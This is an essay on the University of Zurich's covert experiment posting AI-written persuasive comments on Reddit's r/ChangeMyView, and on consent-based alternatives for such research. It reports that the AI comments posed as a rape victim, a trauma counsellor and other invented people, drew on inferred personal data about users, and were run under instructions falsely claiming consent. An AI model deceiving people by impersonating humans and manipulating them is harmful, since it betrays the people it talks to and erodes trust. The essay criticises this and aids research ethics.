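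Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich posted comments written by language models on Reddit without disclosing that a model had written them. They used the forum r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion, others argue against it, and the original poster awards a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. The team chose this approach because, according to its summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), earlier studies of persuasion had relied on artificial settings and often on paid participants who knew that researchers were watching. The team replied to 1,061 posts and kept the 478 that had not since disappeared. The comments earned a delta 9 to 18 percent of the time, depending on how the model had produced them, compared with 3 percent for ordinary users' comments.

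Many of the comments also relied on invented identities or experiences. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them and found that 43 percent claimed a personal identity or experience. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another model first inferred the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* prints the instructions for that step, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

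The university's ethics committee had called the project exceptionally challenging. It advised the team to justify the method better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March, after it had ended, and the moderators told the users on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, described it as one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that the forum's members might no longer trust that they were arguing with people. The principal investigator received a formal warning. The university at first defended publication, saying the findings were important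 and the risks minimal, but the researchers then decided not to publish.

The team argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that a researcher had checked every comment for harm. The first two points have some merit, since fraudsters and propagandists don't warn people either. But the experiment was badly designed to answer the question that required the deception. Every version concealed the AI, so the results can't show how much of the persuasion depended on readers thinking a person had written to them. The comparison with ordinary users wasn't randomized, and the system posted the best of 16 drafts, which those users didn't do. The summary also says that users "never raised concerns" about AI, but nobody asked them, and a reader who suspects a bot may just leave without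 saying so.

### Asking afterwards or asking beforehand

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, says research without consent is acceptable only if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method is available, and the knowledge is worth it. Researchers must also tell participants as soon as possible, let them withdraw their data, and get permission from whoever is responsible for the community, as they would from a school's administration. Hurst thinks the invented trauma therapist probably broke the first condition, though she admits she might not have foreseen it. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) sets out the American rules for waiving consent, which are similar but don't mention a community's permission.

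Disclosing a deception only after the test keeps participants from expecting it, but researchers often do this poorly or not at all. *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* describes a Twitter experiment that used undisclosed accounts under a waiver of consent and never told the users. The paper argues that the risk was minimal partly because people are often misinformed about who runs a Twitter account. That reasoning would give researchers more freedom to deceive people as online deception became more common.

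*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) had a better case for low risk, since its accounts only gave awards to Reddit users. The same automated procedure ran all the accounts, while some had profiles identifying them as bots and others had human profiles. This isolates the effect of the label, which the Zurich experiment couldn't do. But the plan for informing participants was a single public post when the study came out, which many of them will never see.

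Social media users care about knowing when they are being studied. Straub, Burton and colleagues (2024) surveyed 499 American users for *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments*, and 38 percent rated participants' awareness of a study as extremely important, a larger share than for any of the eight other design features. The same respondents still found four real experiments somewhat acceptable overall. The survey came before the Zurich affair, and users may have become less accepting since.

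Alternatively, researchers can ask participants for permission to deceive them. According to Oregon State University's *Benign behavioral interventions*, one American exemption for low-risk studies covers deception only if people agree beforehand to take part, knowing that the researchers will hide or misrepresent what the study involves or what it is for. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) used such authorised deception to study AI agents with hidden incentives. Participants gave consent first and were told of the incentive at the end of the session. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), participants knew that they would talk to an AI that imitated human behaviour. They learned only later what conversational strategies it had used, and could then withdraw their data.

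A test of unwarned judges depends on surprise, which is lost if they are told that their partner is an AI. The organiser could preserve most of that surprise by recruiting a panel of volunteers who agree that one of their online contacts in the next three months might be a machine. If each volunteer had 300 contacts in that time and one was the machine, the odds against any particular contact being the machine would be 299 to 1, which is not far from having no warning. The organiser could then ask the volunteers what they had thought of several contacts, including real people, before revealing which was the machine.

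Agreeing to this might still make volunteers more watchful. The organiser can estimate that effect by randomly varying how long after consent the bot appears, because any suspicion caused by agreeing should fade over time. The people who refuse are a more serious problem, since they may be easier or harder to fool than the volunteers. The consent form also has to be frank, because the University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024) rules out deceiving people about anything that would affect their willingness to take part. For many people, that would include a machine that pretends to have survived a rape.

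A volunteer's consent doesn't cover the other members of a forum. In *Outer Limits*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a browser extension that can protect them. It replaces posts and comments on a real Reddit page, but only on the volunteer's screen, and it intercepts votes and replies before they reach Reddit. In a trial with 219 people, the researchers showed some participants altered posts and others authentic ones, and warned a random half that the posts might have been altered. Neither the alterations nor the warning significantly changed how unusual participants found the pages, and the differences were small enough to pass an equivalence test.

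Mao and colleagues used a generous equivalence margin of half a standard deviation, which they hadn't chosen in advance. One of the two authentic posts was an odd baseline for normality because its owner had deleted the title and text. Everybody had installed the extension, so even the unwarned half knew they were in a study. The method suits tests of whether readers notice AI-written comments. It would need more work to test a bot that answers back, since volunteers' replies currently go into a database and get no response.

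To study live conversation in an existing forum, researchers would still have to ask the people who run it. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView had helped with several earlier studies, and one of them told Retraction Watch that they were happy to assist researchers who approached them first. They might have refused to let bots pose as trauma victims, but a study of whether members notice AI-written arguments doesn't need bots to do that.
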